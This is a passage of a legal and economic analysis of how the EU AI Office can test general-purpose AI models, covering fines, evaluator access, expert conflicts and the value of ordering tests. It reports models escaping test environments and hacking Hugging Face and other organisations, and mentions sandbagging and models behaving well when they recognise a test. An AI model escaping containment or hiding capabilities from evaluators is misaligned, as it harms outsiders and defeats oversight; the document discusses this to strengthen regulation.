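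The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the 3% maximum fine described earlier for infringing the Act, mishandling an information request, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, or failing to provide access. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. By comparison, the FDA can seek at most $10 million for a missed drug study.

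The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent misconduct, and must consider how serious it was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission had proposed 14 days, while CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

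A fine does not by itself give testers access to the model. Daily or weekly penalties would put more pressure on a company that keeps refusing, and both Article 101 and the implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments". But neither specifies when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. Uuk (2026) pointed out this gap in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. The Commission did not fill the gap. A company might therefore refuse access and spend months contesting the fine while its model stayed on sale.

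PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) describes a complaint by AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that developers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final regulation has no special procedure for this either. A developer can ask for more time or challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but going to court does not normally suspend it.

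If the danger is urgent, the Commission can also order the interim measures described earlier, such as keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the AI Act, which in its view allows interim measures only against AI systems (the products built on models), not the models themselves. The objection is serious because an implementing regulation cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not provide. The Commission could respond that Article 93 already lets it request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, though that article does not mention interim measures. Uuk supported the power and wanted the Commission to be able to use it after formal proceedings had opened as well. The final text keeps the power but lets the Commission use it only before proceedings open.

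CCIA Europe also complained that developers would have no right to be heard before an interim measure. *Recital 164* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) may help model developers, since it extends to them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the article CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to follow.

### What the testers can reach

Article 92 covers access briefly. It mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which customers' software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

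The testers' access may include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and the computers that host it. Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while using the model. The European Commission's wording could allow more access than the company's own employees have. The Commission must specify the means and conditions of access in each decision, and the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

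Uuk argues for such deep access because a test through an API can miss important risks. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately performed worse than it could. With the weights, testers can examine what happens inside the model or train it further to bring out abilities it did not show. Uuk also wanted the regulation to state that testers may use versions of the model without its safety measures. The final text does not mention such versions, but employee-level access would presumably cover any that staff can use.

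The Commission may also set minimum standards for how fast the model responds and how much work it can handle at once. These standards could decide whether a test is possible. Two hundred software tasks of eight hours each would take about 67 days if the testers could run only one at a time, but 32 hours if they could run 50 at once. Without a minimum, a company could grant access but make it so slow that the test never finished. The regulation leaves open who pays for the computing, which could be expensive for long tasks.

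The Commission can require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the secret test tasks in its logs. CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs for security, and that Article 55 requires them to protect these models against cyberattacks. The objection has some force, because if someone stole a tester's password, the developer might have no record of the thief copying the weights. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that preserve the logs. The Commission could also keep its own logs and withhold them from the developer until the evaluation was over, which nothing in the regulation seems to prevent.

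Companies' other main worry is their trade secrets. A developer's weights are most of what it sells, and an expert who leaked them could do far more damage than one who leaked a report. The regulation has several protections:

- Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and to maintaining appropriate security throughout their appointment.
- Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, security protocols.
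- Experts must follow the Act's rules on cybersecurity and on requesting only necessary data, which also apply to public authorities.
- The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

CCIA Europe had also asked for a requirement that experts delete data when their appointment ends and a ban on the same expert evaluating competing developers. The final regulation contains neither, though it does require the Commission to take an expert's previous evaluations into account. For the most sensitive tests, the Commission could reduce the risk by having experts work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay on the developer's premises.

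Uuk also asked for rules on how long evaluations should last and for published summaries of the results, but neither request was met. The Commission may choose to publish a summary, but if it does not, customers may never learn that it tested a model.

### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

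The Commission's main answer is to use outside experts. It can invite applications and keep a standing list of people to call on, hire experts under the EU's normal contracting rules, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. One part of that contract covers evaluating AI agents, which would be relevant to long software tasks.

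The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members with expertise in subjects such as testing models' capabilities, cyberattacks and ways to reduce risk. They serve renewable 24-month terms. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models and on whether people will remain able to monitor them. The panel answers doubts about the Commission's expertise well, but doubts about its capacity less well. Most members work in academia, so they probably cannot all spend weeks building software tasks for a sabotage test. The AI Office's staff would also still have to choose the question, manage the experts and interpret the results.

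Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer under evaluation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Each expert must also declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft.

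Uuk compares these rules unfavourably with those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. But because there are so few qualified candidates, Uuk also proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, and tightening the rules after that. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the experts cut their ties when they start. Uuk also proposed a 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation, which would have addressed the risk of experts going easy on a future employer, but the regulation does not include one.

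A developer can send the Commission reasoned comments on the experts who will test its model. This was a concession to companies after CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave them no formal way to object. A developer might know about an expert's past lawsuit or ties to a competitor that the Commission had missed. But the comments can lead to an expert's dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The high bar makes sense, because a veto would let developers reject the testers most likely to find problems.

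CCIA Europe's concern about the scientific panel is harder to dismiss, because panel members can vote to send an alert about a model and then accept an appointment to test it. An expert who has already argued that a model is dangerous may find it awkward to report otherwise. The Commission could avoid this by choosing testers who had not worked on the alert, but the regulation does not require it.

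### Can the Commission order the developer to run a test?

Article 92 probably does not let the Commission directly order a developer to run additional tests. It gives the Commission access for its own evaluation, and the developer has complied once it has provided that access. An order to test would be useful because the developer has far more staff and computing power than the AI Office. Any authority to issue such an order would have to come from elsewhere in the Act.

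The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one part of the voluntary code for developers, lists the usual methods for interpreting EU rules. Lawyers look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the rule's purpose. They also ask whether a measure is proportionate and whether an interpretation would let the rule work in practice (*effet utile*). These methods lead to different interpretations of the AI Act.

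The Commission's best textual argument is the phrase "any additional information" in Article 91. If the phrase covered only existing information, the companies that had tested least would have the least to hand over. Article 55 already requires developers to evaluate these models, so the Commission could argue that it is only asking for results the company should already have. The NRC's Fukushima letters show that an information request can compel months of new calculation.

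The arguments against this reading seem stronger. The developer has to "supply" information, which normally means handing over something it has or can readily work out. The Commission would also have much less need for Article 92 if Article 91 let it order any test it wanted. EU lawmakers know how to write a power to demand new studies, as they did in REACH. And the fines for bad answers cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, while the answer "we have no results on sabotage" may be none of these.

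A reading between these could allow requests that require work but no new experiment, such as a search of the company's records of past tasks. The Commission would have a weaker legal case for asking the company to build two hundred new tasks and run the model on them.

Article 55 gives the Commission a different kind of leverage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists duties to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. A company that ignores an important risk may be breaking the law, and the Commission can fine it. The Commission could therefore tell the company that it considers the lack of a sabotage test an infringement, and the company might well run one to avoid the fine.

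How well this works depends on what other developers do. If most of them already tested for sabotage on long tasks, the company would struggle to argue that its evaluations were state of the art. It could more easily defend leaving out a test that a researcher had invented the month before. Article 55 is therefore most useful for making a company catch up with its competitors. It is least useful for a new risk that nobody has tested for, where the AI Office would probably have to run the test itself. Article 55 also sets only a general duty, so the company could choose a different method from the one the Commission had in mind.

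In the European Commission's text, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duties to test for systemic risks. Articles 53 and 54 mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.

The omission looks deliberate, or at least too clear for the Commission to ignore. Lawmakers wrote a separate rule for systemic risks that makes requests for mitigation depend on a prior evaluation. The omission could still be a drafting mistake, since Recital 164 refers to enforcing developers' obligations through requests for "appropriate measures" without excluding Article 55, and it would be odd if the Commission could order a company to fix its paperwork but not its safety tests. However, a recital cannot override the articles of a law.

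The Commission could plausibly describe a test as a mitigation measure if its own evaluation had already found sabotage and it required the company to monitor the model and repeat the test after each fix. This would not help the Commission order a first test, because the AI Office would already have run one by then.

The Commission's power under Article 93 to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled does not expressly depend on a prior evaluation. The Commission could tell a company that it will restrict the model until it sees test results on sabotage, much as the FDA holds back a drug. But the measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and taking a widely used model away from its customers over one missing test would be hard to justify, especially when the AI Office could ask for access and run the test itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes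 a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission would restrict or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

The most likely way to get a binding promise to run a particular test is for the developer to offer one. During a structured dialogue under Article 93, the developer of a model with systemic risk can propose commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, the developer might commit to monitoring long tasks for sabotage and to checking every three months, on two hundred tasks the AI Office has approved, that the monitoring works. If it broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed. The developer has a reason to offer such commitments if it expects a fine or restrictions otherwise, but the Commission cannot force it to offer them.

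The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes some of these arguments easier for the Commission. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to Christoph. The European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions point to parts of the code that cover model autonomy and use in agents. If a signatory had never tested its model on long, unmonitored tasks, the AI Office could point to the company's own commitments instead of arguing about the state of the art. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But a voluntary code cannot add a power to order tests that is missing from the Act. Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more, and more detailed, information requests. These give the AI Office more chances to find a missing test but do not oblige the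 company to run it.

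## The AI Office's first requests, and whether its powers reach unreleased models

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent companies questions but, as far as the public record shows, did not test any model under Article 92. Its most pointed questions concern models that broke out of internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models before release. If it doesn't, the AI Office may have to wait until a model is on the market to check whether its developer left out a test.

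### The August requests

The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found them less simple than the title suggested. Before August the AI Office had been very cooperative, but it now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have worked out whether their models posed a systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

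Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests within days. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

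The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions were about copyright. Euractiv's account suggests the safety questions went to a smaller group, and Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one before resorting to fines.

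As Virkkunen described them, none of these questions requires a new test, but the one about outside evaluators could still expose a gap in testing. The AI company in the earlier example would have to describe what it let outsiders examine, and an attentive reader at the AI Office might notice that nobody had looked for sabotage on long tasks.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

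These incidents differ from the missing sabotage test because they happened while the companies were testing their models. They prompted questions because a test that harms outsiders suggests the developer misjudged what the model could do or how well the test environment would contain it.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in an interview reported on 12 October, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

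The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives the fullest official account of the questions. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after its special meeting on 9 October. Virkkunen already described requests to the most advanced developers at that meeting, so the two companies may have received more than one set of questions.

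A company could answer all these questions fully without running a new experiment, though its existing reports would not be enough. It might have to search the logs of a huge number of test runs to list every breach, and staff would have to write an account of what had changed. If the company said it had rebuilt its test environment, for example, the AI Office would have a description of the repair but no independent evidence that the new environment could contain a model trying to escape.

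On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and its unnamed sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### No evaluations announced so far

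By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluations, and neither it nor the scientific panel had announced a qualified alert. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the spokesperson's word "only" is fairly good evidence that the AI Office had not gone beyond asking questions about the incidents. For other developers, the only evidence is the lack of an announcement, which is weaker because the Commission does not have to publish its evaluations.

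The panel has not had long to produce an alert. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert in the first ten months of that period. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when its members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

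The panel also needs support from fewer members to request information than to issue an alert. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a third of the members, currently 20 of 60, can authorise an information request, whereas an alert needs a majority.

Staffing may be another reason. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety before the enforcement powers began. These staff can send the same questions to many companies at once, but each evaluation needs its own test tasks, computing and experts. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler.

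The AI Office may also have had less need to compel access. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model months earlier, before the AI Office could demand it. ENISA's tests count as Article 92 evaluations only if the Commission appointed the agency to carry them out under that article, and the Commission has not announced such an appointment.

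The EPA took almost four years to issue its first test order under the 2016 law, so four months without an evaluation does not show that the AI Office won't use its power.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before that point. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the October requests as raising the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers cited in Constantin's article think the exemption places testing outside the Act.

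They argue that the AI Office can question the developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate those models, but that a model still in development is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the Office has nothing to evaluate. There is also a sensible reason for the exemption. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour in order to study it, and a company that expects a fine whenever a test turns out badly may run fewer tests or write less down. That reason is weaker when the test has harmed someone outside the company, although the victims can still rely on ordinary laws against hacking.

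One of several arguments on the other side is that the Act's safety duties cover a model's whole life. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for measures throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers treat as starting with the main training run.

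The lawyers could reply that a developer must have done this work by release day, and that the AI Office can check it only from then on. This reading explains the duty to evaluate a model before release quite well, but it explains less well why lawmakers mentioned risks from development, since a model can break into another company's computers long before anyone decides to sell it.

A second argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic both already sell models in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines treat further development of a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model that escaped was a new version of one already on sale, its developer would struggle to call it unreleased. If it was the released version, the exemption would not apply, even though the escape happened during a test. The developer would have a much stronger case for the exemption if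 the model was trained from scratch. The answer depends partly on which model versions were available in the EU, which the Commission declined to say in September, according to Cornelißen.

A third argument comes from incident reporting, because Article 55 obliges developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which suggests that the company thought the Act might apply. The notification is weak evidence of what the law means, because a cautious company may report an incident just in case, and its report cannot give the Commission new powers.

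The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. Asked about the incidents in September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "The AI Act is fully enforced", and Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. Neither addressed the exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested more specifically that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wants to fine either company on that basis, it will have to explain why the exemption does not apply.

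The lawyers seem to have the better argument about a wholly new model that nobody outside the company has used. The exemption is explicit, while the reference to the entire lifecycle is only in a recital. The Commission has a stronger case for new versions of released models.

The AI Office also has a good case for asking questions about any model under Article 91, because an escape from a laboratory is relevant to whether the company assesses risk competently, including for the models it already sells. The October requests may therefore be lawful even if the Office could not have tested the same models under Article 92.

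### Testing before release

Suppose the AI company from the earlier example plans to release a new model in a month, and an employee uses the AI Office's new whistleblower tool to report that nobody has tested the model for sabotage.

If the powers do not reach unreleased models, the AI Office cannot demand access during that month. It can start on release day, but customers would then be relying on the model's work while the Office requests access, waits for the company to comply and runs the tests, perhaps for several weeks. A company that used its model only internally might never face an evaluation. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that sells software written by its model would have trouble meeting the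 first condition.

If the powers do reach unreleased models, the AI Office could demand access straight away. It would often know that a model was coming, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and they can learn this before training ends. However, the developer could release the model before the test results arrived, unless the Commission also restricted the model. The AI Office would also have to choose which version to test. A model can change a lot in its last weeks of training, so a clean result from an early version would be weak evidence about the version that customers get. Testing a nearly finished version would be more useful but would leave less time to fix any problems.

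The AI Office could avoid much of the legal dispute by asking its questions before release and running its tests afterwards. It could ask the company whether it planned to test for sabotage, and warn that it would treat a release without such a test as a breach of Article 55. It could also prepare its own tasks and send the request for access on release day. The company could argue that it did not have to answer before release, but it would know what the AI Office planned to look for. It would probably rather find a problem itself in the remaining month than have the AI Office find it after release.

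## When a further test is worth ordering, and what rates of use show

Every extra test takes time and money, and some produce results that nobody can act on. Before the AI Office demands access to a model to test it for sabotage, it needs a way to judge whether the results would be worth having.

### What a test is worth

Information is valuable to a decision-maker if it might change the decision. Decision theorists define the value of a test as the expected result of the best decision made after seeing its outcome, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it:

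Value of the test = Σ P(r) × U(best decision after result r) − U(best decision without the test)

P(r) is the chance of each result r, U is the expected benefit of a decision minus its expected harm, and Σ means the sum over all results. If the best decision is the same whatever the result, the test is worth nothing. The cost of the test is subtracted afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company would earn €30 million from releasing a new model. There is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage long tasks, which would do €1 billion of damage. A test would catch 80% of flawed models but give a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. Running it would cost €5 million, including the cost of delaying the release.

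Without the test, society would do better to withhold the model. Releasing it brings a benefit of 30 but causes expected damage of 50 (5% of 1,000), for a net loss of 20, while withholding it brings no benefit or damage.

Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be flawed, and the test would catch 40 of them and miss 10. Of the 950 sound models, 855 would pass and 95 would fail by mistake. The last column of the table assumes that, of the 1,000 in damage, the company bears only 20, through refunds and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

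| Result | Models out of 1,000 | Chance of a flaw | Value of release to society | Value of release to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 865 | 1.2% | +18.4 | +29.8 |
| Fail | 135 | 29.6% | −266.3 | +24.1 |

Society should release the model if it passes and withhold it if it fails. That policy is worth 86.5% of 18.4, or about 16, compared with zero for withholding the model untested. The test is therefore worth about 16 to society before subtracting its cost and about 11 afterward.

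The company would release the model even after a failed test, because it would still expect to gain 24. The test is therefore worth nothing to the company, and running it would waste 5. The company would find the test worth paying for only if it bore more than about 226 of the 1,000 in damage.

Making companies liable for more of the damage is one way to close this gap, but it can also discourage useful activities. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, recommend using liability to discourage excessive experimentation when an activity has small benefits for outsiders, and shielding companies from liability when those benefits are large.

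A test order can leave society worse off if the regulator can't act on the result. Under the EU's default rule, the company can release the model untested, at an expected loss to society of 20. If the regulator can only order the test, the company releases the model whatever the result, and the expected loss grows to 25. If the regulator can also keep a failed model off the market, the expected gain to society is 11, which is 31 better than an untested release. Publishing the result might achieve some of this improvement if customers then avoided a model that failed.

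### When the order would be a mistake

Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.5% instead of 5%, and everything else stays the same. Releasing the model without a test is now worth 25 to society. Of 1,000 such models, only five are flawed, and the test catches four of them but also holds back about 100 sound ones. Using the test raises the expected value from 25 to 25.9, so the regulator would spend 5 to gain 0.9.

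The test is also not worth its cost when a flaw is very likely. If the chance were 20%, even a model that passed would be too risky to release, so the regulator should block it without testing. With these numbers, the test is worth its cost when the chance of a flaw is between about 1% and 10%. The regulator therefore needs only a rough estimate of the risk, and it won't have a precise one for a new kind of risk. That is another reason not to make a regulator show evidence of harm first, as the EPA often had to before 2016.

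Whether a test is worth ordering also depends on how many flawed models it catches. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the test has to catch more than about 57% of flawed models to be worth its cost. If it caught only 40%, perhaps because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave well, a pass would be too weak as evidence to justify release, and the test would be worth nothing.

EU law's version of this calculation is the principle of proportionality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how it might apply to testing AI models. The paper's lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. A required evaluation must be suitable, meaning it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. It must also be necessary, so the regulator may not demand it if a less burdensome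 evaluation would be equally effective. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The burden includes the cost of building and running the evaluation and any disruption to the developer's business. Mougan and colleagues would weigh it against the developer's size and consider how far the developer caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that scheduled its launch for next month would have less reason to complain that it had no time for a sabotage test.

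They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is the risk that criminals use a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains the weakness. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic but harder to set up, or CyberGym, which has more varied tasks and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

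Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled method for measuring how informative an evaluation is or weighing that against its burden. The value-of-a-test formula would help with part of this, because it also accounts for what the regulator would do with the result. Even a realistic, rigorous and cheap evaluation is worth nothing if the regulator would make the same decision whatever it showed.

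### Who should control the research

Companies often gather evidence gradually and decide along the way whether to continue. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this as a game between a company that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve its product. The company gains from any approval, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the results as they arrive. The company applies once the evidence is good enough for approval, and gives up if the evidence becomes so bad that more research is not worth the cost.

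Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control:

- **The company controls the research.** It can apply only once, and the evaluator can only say yes or no. The company stops its research as soon as the evidence makes approval just barely worthwhile for the evaluator. They liken this to US drug regulation before 1938.
- **The evaluator can keep asking for more.** It sets a higher bar, because it does not pay for the research. The company then gives up sooner, so more good products never reach the market. This resembles the system after 1938.
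- **The evaluator commits to a standard in advance.** It chooses a lower bar than it would be tempted to demand later, which encourages the company to continue. This resembles the system after 1962.

Both the evaluator and the company do better when the evaluator commits in advance than when it can keep asking for more research indefinitely. If research is free and delay does no harm, committing in advance also gives society the best possible outcome, while company control lets too many bad products through. But if research is expensive enough, company control is the best of the three for society, because the evaluator ignores the company's costs and profits. Sufficiently harmful delays have a similar effect.

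That last result is a serious argument for leaving developers in charge of expensive tests, but it does not fit the EU's AI rules well. In this model, even a company that controls the research has to persuade an evaluator who can refuse approval. A developer in the EU needs nobody's approval to release an AI model, so it may have no reason to do the research at all, like the company in the example above. The result also comes from a model in which the company chooses only how much research to do, not which risks to study.

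The finding about open-ended demands seems more useful for AI. If a regulator can always ask for one more test before approval, companies may abandon good products, and the regulator may end up with less evidence. The regulator can reduce this problem by saying in advance what evidence will be enough, as the FDA partly does when it agrees on a trial's design before the trial begins.

The certification standard also affects which tests sellers choose. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers control the testing, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard could make the results more informative while reducing total spending on testing.

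### What silence reveals

One could object that regulators don't need to order tests, because customers can draw their own conclusions from a company's silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller is allowed to stay silent but not to lie. If the seller claims the box holds at least six apples, buyers should assume it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller claims nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Sellers therefore do best to reveal the true number, even when it is low.

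*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches a similar conclusion for salesmen facing customers and companies facing regulators. If disclosure costs nothing and the customer or regulator can tell when information is missing, they should assume the worst, and the salesman or company should disclose everything.

Grossman's reasoning depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. If customers knew that every AI company had run a sabotage test, each company that passed would publish the result, and customers would treat the others as having failed. But an AI company may never have run the test, and outsiders usually cannot tell. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the economist Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that outsiders then cannot distinguish those who withhold information from those who have none.

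The earlier hypothetical shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose half of 2,000 companies run the sabotage test. The 865 that pass publish their results, while the 135 that fail and the 1,000 that never tested say nothing. About 8% of the silent companies have a flawed model, compared with 5% of all companies. If customers knew that every company had run the test, silence would mean a failed test and a 30% chance of a flaw.

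A company can also choose what to learn. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) analyses a situation in which a sender ends up revealing everything it has learned but still influences the receiver by choosing what to investigate. A company can influence a regulator in the same way if its evaluation plan covers only biological weapons and hacking, even if it reports every result.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 finding by the economist Emeric Henry that a company may do more research when it does it in private, to counter the suspicion that it is publishing only the good results. This depends on the audience being suspicious.

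AI companies do select what to show. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) observes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. Outsiders who don't know how many variants a company tried cannot tell how much of a good score is due to picking the best one.

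A company's failure to report a result is more informative if the company has to say which tests it ran. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks developers whether they ran evaluations on earlier versions of a model without reporting them. A regulator could ask the same question in an information request, though the answer would not supply the missing results. A duty to publish results can discourage testing, because a company that does not test has no bad results to disclose. A test order avoids this problem because it requires the company to run the test.

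### Reading the rates of use

How often regulators use these powers does not by itself show how well they work. A rarely used power may be too weak to matter, or the threat of it may work so well that the regulator seldom has to use it.

Suppose the company in the first example must test for sabotage and withhold its model if the model fails. Obeying costs it about 8 in testing and lost sales. If it skips the test, there is a 10% chance that the regulator notices and fines it. With a fine of 100, the expected penalty is 10, so companies run the test and the regulator never fines anyone. If the fine is only 50, the expected penalty falls to 5, so companies skip the test and the regulator fines one in ten of them, using its power more often even though the law is less effective.

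What companies do when the regulator does not act helps show whether a rarely used power is weak or a strong deterrent. The FDA's barely used fines for late postmarketing studies look weak by this standard, because a quarter of the open safety studies were behind schedule or had ended early.

Threats and informal requests rarely appear in the statistics. In September 2026 the Commission's spokesman told AI developers it was "high time" to "get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. Any tests a developer added to its plan in response would not appear in a count of Article 92 evaluations. Similarly, the NRC asked fewer formal questions about reactor designs after 2014, but it was also relying more on audits, so the drop does not show that its reviews became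 less demanding.

Companies also adjust their plans before a regulator asks. A drug company that reads a competitor's refusal letter may add a trial before it applies, which is a success for the regulator. It may also abandon a drug because the trial would cost too much, which may be a loss for patients. Neither response adds to the number of refusals.

The choice of denominator can change a rate greatly, even within one agency. Each of the following figures could be described as the share of applications that the FDA blocks. The FDA refused to file 4% of the applications it received between 2008 and 2017. At an earlier stage, when companies ask to begin testing a drug on people, it put 8.9% of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013 on hold, according to a figure cited by Henry and Ottaviani, and eventually authorised about half of the ones on hold. In the JAMA study of new drugs, it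 turned down half of first submissions.

The table gives one rate for each power.

| Power | Rate of use | What is the rate measured against? | Who counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA refusal before approval | 32 of 61 letters (52%) called for a new clinical trial | Refusal letters, not all applications | FDA researchers |
| FDA requirements after approval | 252 new requirements in fiscal 2024 | One year, with safety, children's and confirmatory studies combined | FDA |
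| NRC questions during a review | 2,378 questions about the APR1400 | One reactor design, before the review had finished | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| EPA test orders | 23 orders covering 15 chemicals | About ten years since the 2016 law | EPA |
| AI Office evaluations under Article 92 | None announced | The first four months of enforcement | Nobody, but the Commission has announced none |

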